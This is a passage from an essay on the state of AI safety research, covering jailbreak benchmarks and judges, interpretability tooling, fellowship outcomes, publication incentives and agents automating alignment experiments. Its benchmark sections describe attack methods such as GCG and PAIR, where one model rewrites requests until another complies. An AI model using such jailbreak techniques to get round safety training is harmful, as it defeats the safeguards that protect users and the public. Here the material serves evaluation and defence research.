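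The paper recommends collecting several responses that the judge considers harmful before counting an attack as successful. If only a quarter of such responses are actually harmful, a single one is weak evidence, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of five independent responses is harmful. Beyer and colleagues suggest that every paper on a new attack or defence include a manual check of about 100 responses. Both remedies take few resources compared with the attacks, and neither requires a new suite.

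### Opponents who adapt

As with image classifiers, a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's robustness. HarmBench, for example, introduced R2D2, a model trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a Llama 2 model of similar size. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2's training used the same target phrases that GCG tries to make a model produce.

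The suite revealed this weakness because it included PAIR as well as GCG, but it would have missed a weakness to an attack that nobody had added yet. For this reason, Chao and colleagues standardised the scoring but not the attacks, and they describe the success rate of an attack copied from an undefended model as only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. This makes it harder to tell whether a high success rate reflects a weak defence or a skilled attacker, but that matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether the defence can be broken.

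Tests on language-model leaderboards are also harder to check than those on RobustBench. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that image researchers could check a test by removing all limits on the attacker. If the defence still held, the test was flawed, because an attacker without limits can replace the whole image. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, so researchers could learn little about the quality of a test from a failed attack. Schwinn and colleagues still favour shared leaderboards, but want them to use open models, which others can retest.

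### Fixing a poor definition in place

A suite can also make a bad definition permanent. HarmBench includes 100 tasks that a model fails if it reproduces copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a poor score may reflect the developer's choice rather than a failure under attack. An overall score that combines copyright with weapons and harassment hides the difference. They recommend a separate test for each type of harm.

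Such disputes are common. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They cite harmlessness as an example from alignment benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT define a successful attack differently, and both definitions are reasonable. If a model tries to write malicious code but the program doesn't work, HarmBench counts a success because it measures whether safety training made the model refuse. StrongREJECT gives a useless answer little credit because it measures how much the attacker gained. A developer who wants to improve refusals needs HarmBench's measure, while someone estimating the danger to the public needs StrongREJECT's. Researchers cause confusion when they report either number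 simply as the attack success rate.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard criteria from the social sciences for testing whether benchmarks measure the same construct. Scores on tests of the same construct should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that construct from others. If models' rankings on two jailbreak suites agreed no better than their rankings on a jailbreak suite and a mathematics test, there would be little reason to think the two suites measured the same kind of robustness.

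A common reply is that fields can make progress with flawed measures. Beyer and colleagues, who present this as an opposing view, give the example of image generation, which advanced rapidly although critics considered its main scores biased. But anyone can look at a picture and see whether it is better. Harmful instructions are much harder to check, so a flawed jailbreak score is likely to mislead researchers for longer. A better reply is that a suite makes its definition public. Schwinn and colleagues could criticise the copyright tasks because HarmBench listed them. Their criticism would have been harder to make if each team had scored its own private examples.

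Attempts to make scoring more reliable can also narrow a suite's definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected the 41 tasks on which judges were most accurate, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But if subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the paper suggests, selecting tasks this way could remove some of the harms that most need study.

### Too many suites

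If every team publishes its own suite, researchers again have to choose among incompatible tests. Röttger and colleagues found 144 open datasets for language model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024, including 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. They report that developers and popular benchmarks use only a small fraction of these datasets, and in highly idiosyncratic ways. The online version, *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), listed 149 in April 2025. The small increase doesn't show that growth had slowed, because the total depends on how often the catalogue is updated.

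Of the 144 datasets, 112 were only for evaluation, and six contained examples of good behaviour made specifically for training models. This suggests that building another test is often less valuable than working on ways to fix the behaviour it would measure, although developers can also use some evaluation data for training.

The three jailbreak suites appeared within weeks of one another and have overlapping aims, but they did more than duplicate each other. JailbreakBench took 27% of its requests from HarmBench and a related competition, and the two teams that didn't build HarmBench each tested its judge on their own data. Their results differed considerably. Souly and colleagues found HarmBench's judge almost as close to human ratings as their own judge, while Chao and colleagues found that it agreed with experts only 78.3% of the time. A single suite would not have shown how much a judge's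 accuracy depends on the examples.

A fourth general suite would have to offer something more specific, such as requests in languages other than English or conversations with real users. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 78.5% of the datasets are only in English, and very few contain conversations with real users. Without such an addition, repairing an existing suite would probably help more people. Beyer and colleagues think researchers get too little academic credit for maintaining shared software to justify the effort, whereas a new suite can be published as a paper.

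## Shared tools, open models and trained researchers

A field that doesn't reward people for maintaining shared software loses part of the benefit of its size. Interpretability researchers have done better than most at sharing tools. They have common libraries, a public website of SAE features and large open releases from Google DeepMind, so their field offers the strongest case that growth makes empirical research more productive. That case relies on researchers reusing existing software, rich laboratories releasing what smaller groups couldn't afford to make, and people learning the methods on easy problems before going on to harder ones.

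### Tools for interpretability

Neel Nanda created the software library TransformerLens to minimize the delay between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. Two other developers now maintain it. The library loads an open language model and lets the user save, edit, remove or replace any of its internal activations while the model runs. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves, but the interpretability team at Google DeepMind called good tooling essential in a progress update, particularly for saving and changing activations, and described its own solutions for JAX, the programming framework it uses.

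TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists research that involved the library. One entry is a 2023 paper on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. Two of its five authors, Nanda and Tom Lieberum, later worked on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of SAEs for much larger models.

SAELens is a similar library for SAEs. Researchers can use it to download existing SAEs, train their own and produce a page of information about each feature, according to SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. David Chanin, one of its two maintainers, audited SAEBench. The tutorials for Bloom, Tigges and colleagues' *SAELens* (2024) include one on testing SAE designs with synthetic data, as Chanin did in that audit. Newcomers can therefore start with a better test than the developers of the first variants had.

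Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up SAE features without running a model. Lin and Bloom announced it in March 2024 as a platform for accelerating SAE research, in a post that *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites. The site also hosts the interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope. Ready-made feature descriptions like those on Neuronpedia helped Kantamneni and Engels find flaws in datasets.

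Gemma Scope probably saved other researchers the most money. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released over 2,000 SAEs, which cover every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. They report using over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes (over 20,000 terabytes) of activations.

A single SAE takes much less compute to train. By the paper's figures, one with 131,000 features takes about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips once the activations are on disk. A university group with good hardware could therefore have studied one layer without Gemma Scope, and most earlier work on modern models studied only one. Few groups could have trained a complete set, which researchers need to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

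Some of the best-known findings about SAEs on these models are negative. Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that simpler methods worked at least as well as SAEs in tests on Gemma 2. Neither team needed to train a full set of SAEs first, because Gemma Scope already supplied them. This counts in favour of the release, because Lieberum and colleagues had named testing the whole approach as an open problem and made it much easier for others to do.

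Some of these tools will probably stay useful longer than others. If researchers gave up on SAEs, Gemma Scope would lose most of its value, but TransformerLens would keep its value because linear probes also need a model's activations. Gemma Scope also covers only one family of models, so DeepMind had to train a new collection when Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes this successor, Gemma Scope 2, as covering all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A field that depends on such releases has to keep funding them, so usable tools accumulate more slowly than publications.

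### Cost per paper and value per paper

A shared tool takes fewer resources per paper when more people use it, but it doesn't follow that the next paper will be more valuable. People who defend growing fields often conflate these two claims.

Suppose a collection of SAEs costs $1 million to produce, and each paper that uses it costs another $20,000. Suppose also that the first paper is worth $400,000, the second is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on.

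| Papers so far | Average cost per paper | Value of the latest paper | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $120,000 | $40,000 | −$28,000 |
| 20 | $70,000 | $20,000 | +$39,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $4,000 | −$925,000 |

The average cost falls by three quarters between the 10th paper and the 100th. But every paper after the 20th costs more than it is worth, and by the 100th the project has gone from a small profit to a large loss. The falling average alone would make the field look efficient. The $1 million can't be recovered, so it is irrelevant to whether anyone should write paper 101.

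The release cuts the cost of a first paper from $1,020,000 to $20,000 for a team that needs the full collection. Many studies that nobody could have justified before become worth doing. However, this gain comes from releasing the collection, and the 50th user does not make the 51st user's work cheaper.

Growth itself raises productivity only if users add something that later users need. If one of the first 20 papers contained a method that doubled the value of every later paper, it would be worth continuing to the 40th. In Jones's equation, φ represents this effect. The nearest examples in SAE research are Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, which Chanin reused, and Jørgensen and Hansen's better feature labels, neither of which required another SAE design.

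Better software can also fill a field with minor papers that are still worth their cost. If it cut the cost of each additional paper to $2,000, it would make sense to continue until the 200th, which would be worth exactly $2,000. This holds only if the cost includes the time of the people who review and read the papers.

### Donoho's argument

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, makes a bolder claim about sharing. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of progress in machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", which means that reproducing somebody else's result takes almost no human effort. He sets three conditions:

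- Researchers share their data.
- They share their code in a form that lets others rerun the whole experiment exactly.
- They compete on open challenges, each with a public dataset, a numerical score and a leaderboard.

When a field meets all three, a researcher can hear of a result, rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and post a better score. Others then build on the change. More people can contribute, and they waste less energy wondering whether a reported result is real. If a field lacks one condition, Donoho thinks the process breaks down:

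| Missing condition | Consequence | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | competitors have no common dataset | clinical research with private patient records |
| Shared code | nobody can build on the winner's method | the Netflix Challenge |
| Open challenge | the field has no defined task to improve on | exploratory data analysis |

He thinks open-source software alone is not enough, because rerunning an experiment requires the entire computing environment, and code speeds up a field only if other people care enough to build on it.

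Friction is a problem in some sciences. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends Donoho's approach to cognitive scientists, cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of code was unusable and only 31% of workflows could be reproduced. Removing such obstacles would save time in almost any field.

It is less certain whether this explains the rapid progress of machine learning. Donoho argues mainly from examples and his own experience. He also describes enormous growth in computing power over the same period, and doesn't try to separate its effect from that of sharing. One of his own examples points to other causes. CASP, a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, has followed all three principles for three decades, he says, but improvement was gradual until machine learning researchers entered and performance jumped. Donoho attributes DeepMind's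 win to "overwhelming computational resources". Openness may still have helped make that jump possible.

Sharing can also spread tools for reasons other than their quality. Donoho gives another example, Seurat, a package for analysing gene activity in single cells. It became so popular that a colleague told him nobody would take their results seriously without it. Donoho studied some of its competitors and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was easy to adopt and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Alignment researchers could likewise adopt an SAE or a jailbreak judge because it comes with a good tutorial.

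Safety research meets the conditions unevenly:

- **Data:** Open datasets are plentiful, and interpretability researchers mostly work on open models. But nobody can exactly repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer has changed it.
- **Code:** Interpretability has widely used libraries, whereas many papers on jailbreak attacks still come with their own code.
- **Challenges:** Image-classifier robustness and jailbreaks have public leaderboards. SAE researchers share scores, but the most precise one is a poor guide to usefulness. Sycophancy researchers have no agreed task at all.

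Image-classifier robustness meets all three conditions better than any other area, yet its yearly gains were smaller after 2020, even with RobustBench in place. This is the main evidence against expecting too much from the conditions. A supporter of Donoho could reply that gains would have been smaller still without shared tools, but sharing evidently can't make a hard problem easy. It also speeds up progress only on what the score measures, so if the score measures the wrong task, the field will improve faster at that task.

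Researchers can get much of the benefit without a leaderboard. In one of its monthly updates, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed "ghost grads", a way to reduce the number of SAE features that never activate. Google DeepMind's team replicated the idea, found that it did worse than the existing method, and fixed it by scaling the adjustment to the share of inactive features. It also tried some suggestions from Anthropic's next update and adopted only one. The team published all this in informal notes, many on results too small for a paper. Such notes save other groups from repeating failed experiments.

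### Where trained researchers go

Unlike software, training has to be paid for again with each person. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, offered each fellow in its summer 2026 programme a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Training also takes senior researchers' time. A typical MATS intake has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to the programme's analysis of its outcomes. Training is worth the money and time if fellows go on to do good work that would not otherwise have happened, especially if they work on problems that few people study.

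Most alumni stay in the field. MATS says that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, also arrived at about 80%, although its author calls this result directional. MATS is one of the nine, so the two figures are not fully independent. The analysis also found that over 10% went on to another fellowship.

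Outcomes soon after training are less settled. MATS found that 61% of scholars in an extension of the programme that began in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. One scholar co-founded Decode Research, and SAELens now appears under that organisation's name.

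None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers, so MATS can choose people who are already capable and committed. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, says that Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", but he says so in a recruitment post. Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed a place would give much better evidence, and MATS already ranks its applicants.

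It is also unclear how the training helps. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about what they had gained. It writes that they named connections and credentials more often than skills, but in its table improved skill is the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, just ahead of a stronger résumé with 30. The difference matters because a more skilled researcher produces more, whereas a credential may only affect which of two equally good people gets a job. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

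MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) calls the organisation's understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be", and the questions it lists for the new analyst include the impact of the marginal fellow. This question will soon matter more, because MATS is moving to three fellowships a year. If each were as large as the one in summer 2026, MATS would train about 360 people a year, compared with 446 in its first four years.

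### Whether people move to harder problems

The alumni figures show whether people stay in AI safety, but not whether they change topics within it. No published study seems to have tracked what researchers from a crowded subfield worked on next. Some have changed topics, however. Nanda and Lieberum went from grokking to SAEs for large models, and DeepMind's team later moved some of its effort to other topics after disappointing results with SAEs.

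Programmes can also send people to less crowded topics from the start. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd put the programme's mix at about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control, with the rest on agency, governance and security. Interpretability makes up a similar share, about 28%, of the safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences. But scalable oversight and control together make up only about 7%, less than half their share at MATS. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is large. MATS has since added a track on biosecurity, a topic with only three papers in the same conference count.

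The main objection is that training also shapes people's taste. A new researcher learns from a mentor which questions are interesting, publishes a first paper on one of them, and builds contacts and a reputation in that area. Moving to another area means giving up some of this. On this view, a crowded subfield mostly trains people to write more papers for it, so each new cohort adds to the crowding.

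The history of adversarial examples partly supports the objection. Many researchers did move from studying altered images to a newer problem, but they chose jailbreaks, where they could use familiar methods.

Hiring may reinforce the effect. Kidd's team surveyed 31 senior people at safety organisations and sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment, "iterators" advance existing lines, and "amplifiers" help larger teams work well. Iterators make up most of the current workforce, and Kidd expects them to make up most future hires. Organisations rarely advertise for connectors. A newcomer who wants a job therefore has good reason to get better at extending existing lines of experiment.

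MATS's selection of mentors could push in the same direction, since it relies mainly on ratings from a committee of 20 to 40 established researchers and leaders. Kidd accepts that the committee may be biased, and MATS adds some mentors for variety. But the committee has tended to give governance research low ratings even though many governance researchers sit on it, so it doesn't simply favour its members' own topics.

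Joshua Engels is also a good counterexample from SAE research. He was a MATS fellow and a lead author of the critical study of SAEs by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Nanda was among his co-authors. Training in a popular method evidently didn't stop him from testing it harshly. Starting newcomers on less crowded problems, as Rando advises, would avoid the question of whether they later leave crowded ones.

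Publication records could show how many researchers who start in crowded areas later move to less studied questions. A study could check what people whose first safety paper was about jailbreaks or SAEs were publishing three years later. If most had moved to questions with few papers, their early work would deserve credit as training even where its results added little. If most were still publishing variations on that work, training more people would mainly add researchers to a subfield that already has too many for its questions.

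## Why researchers enter areas that are already crowded

Joining a crowded subfield can be a sensible choice for a researcher, because a paper can help its author's career even if it adds little to what the field knows. Economists call the author's reward the private return and the value to everyone the social return. When the private return is higher, a topic can attract far more researchers than it needs.

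### A model with 100 authors

Suppose 100 authors write one paper each. A popular topic with n papers is worth 10√n in total, and a paper on any other topic is worth 1. Readers can't tell how much each paper on the popular topic added, so its authors share the credit equally and each gets 10/√n.

With 25 papers on the popular topic, each author gets 2, twice what they could get elsewhere, so more authors join until each gets only 1, at n = 100. But the marginal return, 5/√n, is always half the average return, and it has already fallen to 1 at n = 25.

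| Papers on the popular topic | Credit per author | Value added by the latest paper | Total value from all 100 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 109 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.62 | 121.6 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.01 | 125 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 120.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 |

All 100 authors end up working on the popular topic and produce 100 units of value instead of 125. They would also have produced 100 if the topic had never existed, so crowding cancels the topic's whole benefit. The last author to join gets 1 unit of credit but adds only 0.5, and the other 0.5 comes out of the other 99 authors' shares. Overfishing has the same cause, since each crew counts its own catch but not the loss to other crews.

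The result depends heavily on how readers assign credit. If authors got credit only for what their papers added, they would stop entering the area once it had 25 papers. Citations go disproportionately to older papers, which should discourage late entrants. But a hiring committee that counts publications gives the 100th paper as much credit as the 10th, so authors have a reason to keep entering as long as reviewers accept their papers.

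The private return on other topics may also be lower than the social return. If a paper on another topic is worth 1 to the field but its author has only half the usual chance of publishing it, authors will accept a share as low as 0.5 on the popular topic, which could then attract up to 400 of them.

On the other hand, papers may have benefits that their authors get no credit for, such as tools, data and training. If each paper on the popular topic adds 0.5 units of such benefits, and papers elsewhere add none, 100 authors is exactly the right number. With increasing returns, too few people may enter. Suppose a topic is worth 0.1 × n^1.5 in total. Two hundred authors would produce 283 units there and 200 elsewhere, but the first would earn only 0.1 units, so nobody would start.

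The model also treats authors as interchangeable. But a specialist in jailbreaks who could produce only 0.4 units on any other topic should keep working on them, even as the 100th author in the area.

### Cheap projects with safe results

Most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated safety organisations, so their authors probably respond to the same incentives as other machine learning researchers.

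One incentive is that an experiment on a known safety problem can cost very little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mostly used freely available models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and trained each one for about half an hour on a single chip. Competing to build the best general model costs far more. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies now produce most of the significant models and complains that unequal access to computing decides who can publish. A student who can't build a leading model can still attack one or measure its sycophancy. This would help explain why these topics are popular, though nobody seems to have asked researchers whether it influenced their choice.

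A clear score also makes a paper easier to publish. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers find novelty and significance hard to judge, so they rely on performance instead. People who have to publish regularly therefore avoid projects that might produce a negative result. Suppose a small variation on a known method has an 80% chance of working and is worth 1 unit if it does, while an ambitious project has a 20% chance and is worth 10. The ambitious project is worth 2 units on average, compared with 0.8 for the variation, but a student who needs a paper before graduating should choose the variation.

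There is less evidence about the effect of deadlines and job searches. ICLR's organisers say in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that competition for jobs pressures newcomers and many established researchers to produce far more papers with AI tools. The organisers see a great many submissions, but their statement isn't a study of how students choose topics.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described similar problems before most of today's crowded safety topics existed. They complained that authors presented speculation as explanation, failed to identify what had caused an improvement, used mathematics to impress, and chose misleading terms. They suspected that one cause was the field's rapid growth, which left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. Overworked reviewers might rely on a mental checklist and favour formulaic papers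 over ambitious ones. A jailbreak paper that introduced a new variant, tested it on a standard benchmark and reported a higher success rate would do well on such a checklist.

Lipton and Steinhardt offered these causes as speculation, but they had good examples of wasted effort. In one, a series of published improvements came from better-tuned settings rather than from the new network designs credited for them. When researchers tuned every design equally well, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Karl and colleagues cite a more striking case from medicine. A review identified 2,212 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, examined the 62 most promising, and found no model of clinical use.

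### Conference growth and noisy reviews

In the model, authors stop joining the popular topic because their share of the credit falls. If they are rewarded for accepted papers instead, the acceptance rate would have to fall to deter them, and at the main conferences it has hardly changed. The figures below come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), an ICML fact sheet (2026), and two pages on the website Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

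| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,809 | 5,343 | 27.0% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

ICML received twice as many submissions in 2026 as in 2025 and accepted almost the same share, so the average author's chances barely changed. These figures cover all of machine learning, so reviewers may still have become stricter about particular safety topics. Acceptance rates by topic would show whether they have.

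Peer review is also unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process.

Noise in peer review rewards quantity. Suppose every submission had a 25% chance of acceptance regardless of quality. A researcher who wrote four quick papers would have a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 25% for someone who spent the same time on one careful paper. Reviewers do respond to quality, but the noisier their decisions are, the stronger the case for writing four quick papers.

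Growth probably makes the noise worse, as Lipton and Steinhardt feared. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers in 2025 and relied on more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference, so they added work but no reviewers. Reviewers accepted these papers at about half the usual rate, even after the organisers had rejected a quarter of them without full review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by ICML's 2026 chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that 506 reviewers broke the rules on using language models. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

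Conference rules also partly protect authors whose work duplicates another team's. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to reject a submission because of similar work that appeared online after 1 March, about nine weeks before the deadline. This is fair to authors who couldn't have known of the other paper, but it also makes it safer to work on a problem where several teams are likely to reach the same result at about the same time.

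### Failures that nobody publishes

When two teams succeed with the same idea, readers can at least see the overlap afterwards. Karl and colleagues cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two similar image classifiers that separate teams developed at the same time. But when a team abandons a failed idea without publishing it, later teams can't know that somebody has already tried it.

Unpublished failures can also make a useless method look promising. Suppose 20 teams try such a method, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky improvement. There is a 64% chance that at least one team sees an improvement. If only successful teams publish, readers see the improvement but not the failures. This becomes more likely as more teams work on a topic.

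Karl and colleagues distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from established methods that turn out worse than expected. They think the second kind of result is easier to publish, and safety research has some good examples, such as the broken image-classifier defences and the disappointing tests of SAEs. Failed new methods are probably the more common source of repeated work, because most new ideas fail. But this is an argument from how research works, and Karl and colleagues don't measure wasted effort.

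They also cite a 2021 study by Bobtcheff and colleagues that used game theory to examine when competing researchers would want to publish negative results. Publication benefits both the researchers and society if competition isn't too fierce, but not if the winner takes everything. A team that announces a dead end saves its rivals time, which could help them reach the prize first. So researchers are likely to keep failures secret in the most competitive areas, where many other teams could be about to repeat them.

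One objection is that a failure proves little, since the method might have worked with better tuning. Karl and colleagues reply, correctly, that careless tuning can produce a false success just as easily. But a sound positive result still establishes more than a negative one, because a single setting is enough to show that a method can work but not that it always fails. A negative result therefore needs a wider search or a convincing explanation before it should deter other researchers.

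### When an experiment costs six dollars

Chen and colleagues tested how far AI agents can automate research on known safety problems. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each. The agents read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. They couldn't use benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

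share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the share is 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of them.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. For each problem, their leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the method chosen for further testing worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks are only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and they didn't check whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

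Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

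The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 per method, and each method would also need half an hour on a chip. A human researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200 for one idea.

The agents also crowded around familiar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on Wei and colleagues' 2023 work. On power seeking, 95% used the same general training technique. When Chen and colleagues had another language model reject unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored only 36 and 41, so by this measure people were no more original than the agents were by default. But novelty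 didn't reliably help. In open-ended conversations with Petri, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a fixed score. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. The submissions' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

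The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both spent less than half of their budget for model use. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A larger study might therefore give a more favourable result.

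Together, the two studies suggest that agents have reduced the effort needed for work with a clear score much more than for open-ended work. To see how this could affect a crowded topic in the model, suppose there are 400 authors, and agents let each write four papers on the popular topic in the time one used to take, but don't help with other topics.

| | Authors on the popular topic | Papers on it | Authors elsewhere | Total value |
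|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents, authors follow average credit | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Before agents, best division | 25 | 25 | 375 | 425 |
| With agents, authors follow average credit | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 400 |
| With agents, best division | 100 | 400 | 300 | 500 |

Agents raise the best possible total from 425 to 500, but the actual total stays at 400. The extra papers draw in everyone who was working elsewhere, and the crowding cancels the benefit of cheaper experiments, just as it cancelled the benefit of a good topic.

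This outcome isn't inevitable. Once hiring committees know that an agent can produce a result for a few dollars, they may give people less credit for it. Authors would then have a reason to move to questions that agents handle badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Agents could also repeat old experiments under a shared set of conditions, which few people want to do.

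So far there are more signs of extra papers than of researchers moving to other work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that AI tools have worsened the problem of authors submitting many small variations on one theme. *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* mentions possible cases of people submitting several versions of the same paper. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* reports that NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to that track, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its policy on AI-generated text. But much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools could do much research, so these tools can't be the main cause of the whole trend.

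Developers may also have less use for the extra papers if they can use a model to search for similar methods themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on their Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released version.

### Reviewers, funders and registries

Reviewers could narrow the gap between private and social return by giving credit for what a paper adds. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. By this standard, reviewers should prefer a paper that improves performance with a simple idea and reports two failed attempts over one that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. Rando's criteria for a worthwhile jailbreak paper could serve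 the same purpose in that subfield.

The NeurIPS 2026 handbook lets authors submit papers as negative results, although it sets a high standard for them. The conference's *Call For Papers 2026* also encourages analysis of the limitations of existing methods. Karl and colleagues would go further and have reviewers make a first decision before they see the results.

Most of the other new rules target authors who submit too much. ICML treats an author's other submissions as prior work, and ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. ICLR also allows each author only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and admits that some qualified people may now offer their names to papers they didn't work on. These rules should reduce spam, but they do little about crowding, because 100 separate teams can each submit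 one small variation on the same attack without breaking any rule.

Stricter reviewing would also have drawbacks. ICLR's organisers describe significance as entirely subjective, so reviewers would often disagree about what a paper added. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that high standards could keep out unusual ideas. They also concede that the famous 2012 paper on image classification combined several techniques without testing each one, and that some turned out to be unnecessary. Reviewers should therefore demand more from another variation on a familiar method than from a first attempt at a new question.

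Funders can instead make other topics more attractive. In the model, a grant worth 1 unit per paper on another topic would double that paper's private return, and authors would stop joining the popular topic at 25. Funders wouldn't have to judge how much each paper on the popular topic had added, but they would have to choose good topics to support, and an overly generous call could crowd those topics too. Researchers might also relabel work they were going to do anyway. Karl and colleagues want dedicated money for replication. That is a sensible place to start because funders can easily check whether a team has done a replication.

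Registries of negative results would reduce repeated work, but they wouldn't stop more researchers from joining a popular topic. They also have a poor record in machine learning. Karl and colleagues report that one online journal for negative results has seen little activity in recent years and that preregistration, in which researchers publicly describe a study before running it, hasn't caught on. Because writing up a failure takes time and brings little credit, Karl and colleagues suggest that authors add failed attempts to papers they are already writing. They don't want reviewers to reward this, because some authors might invent failures.

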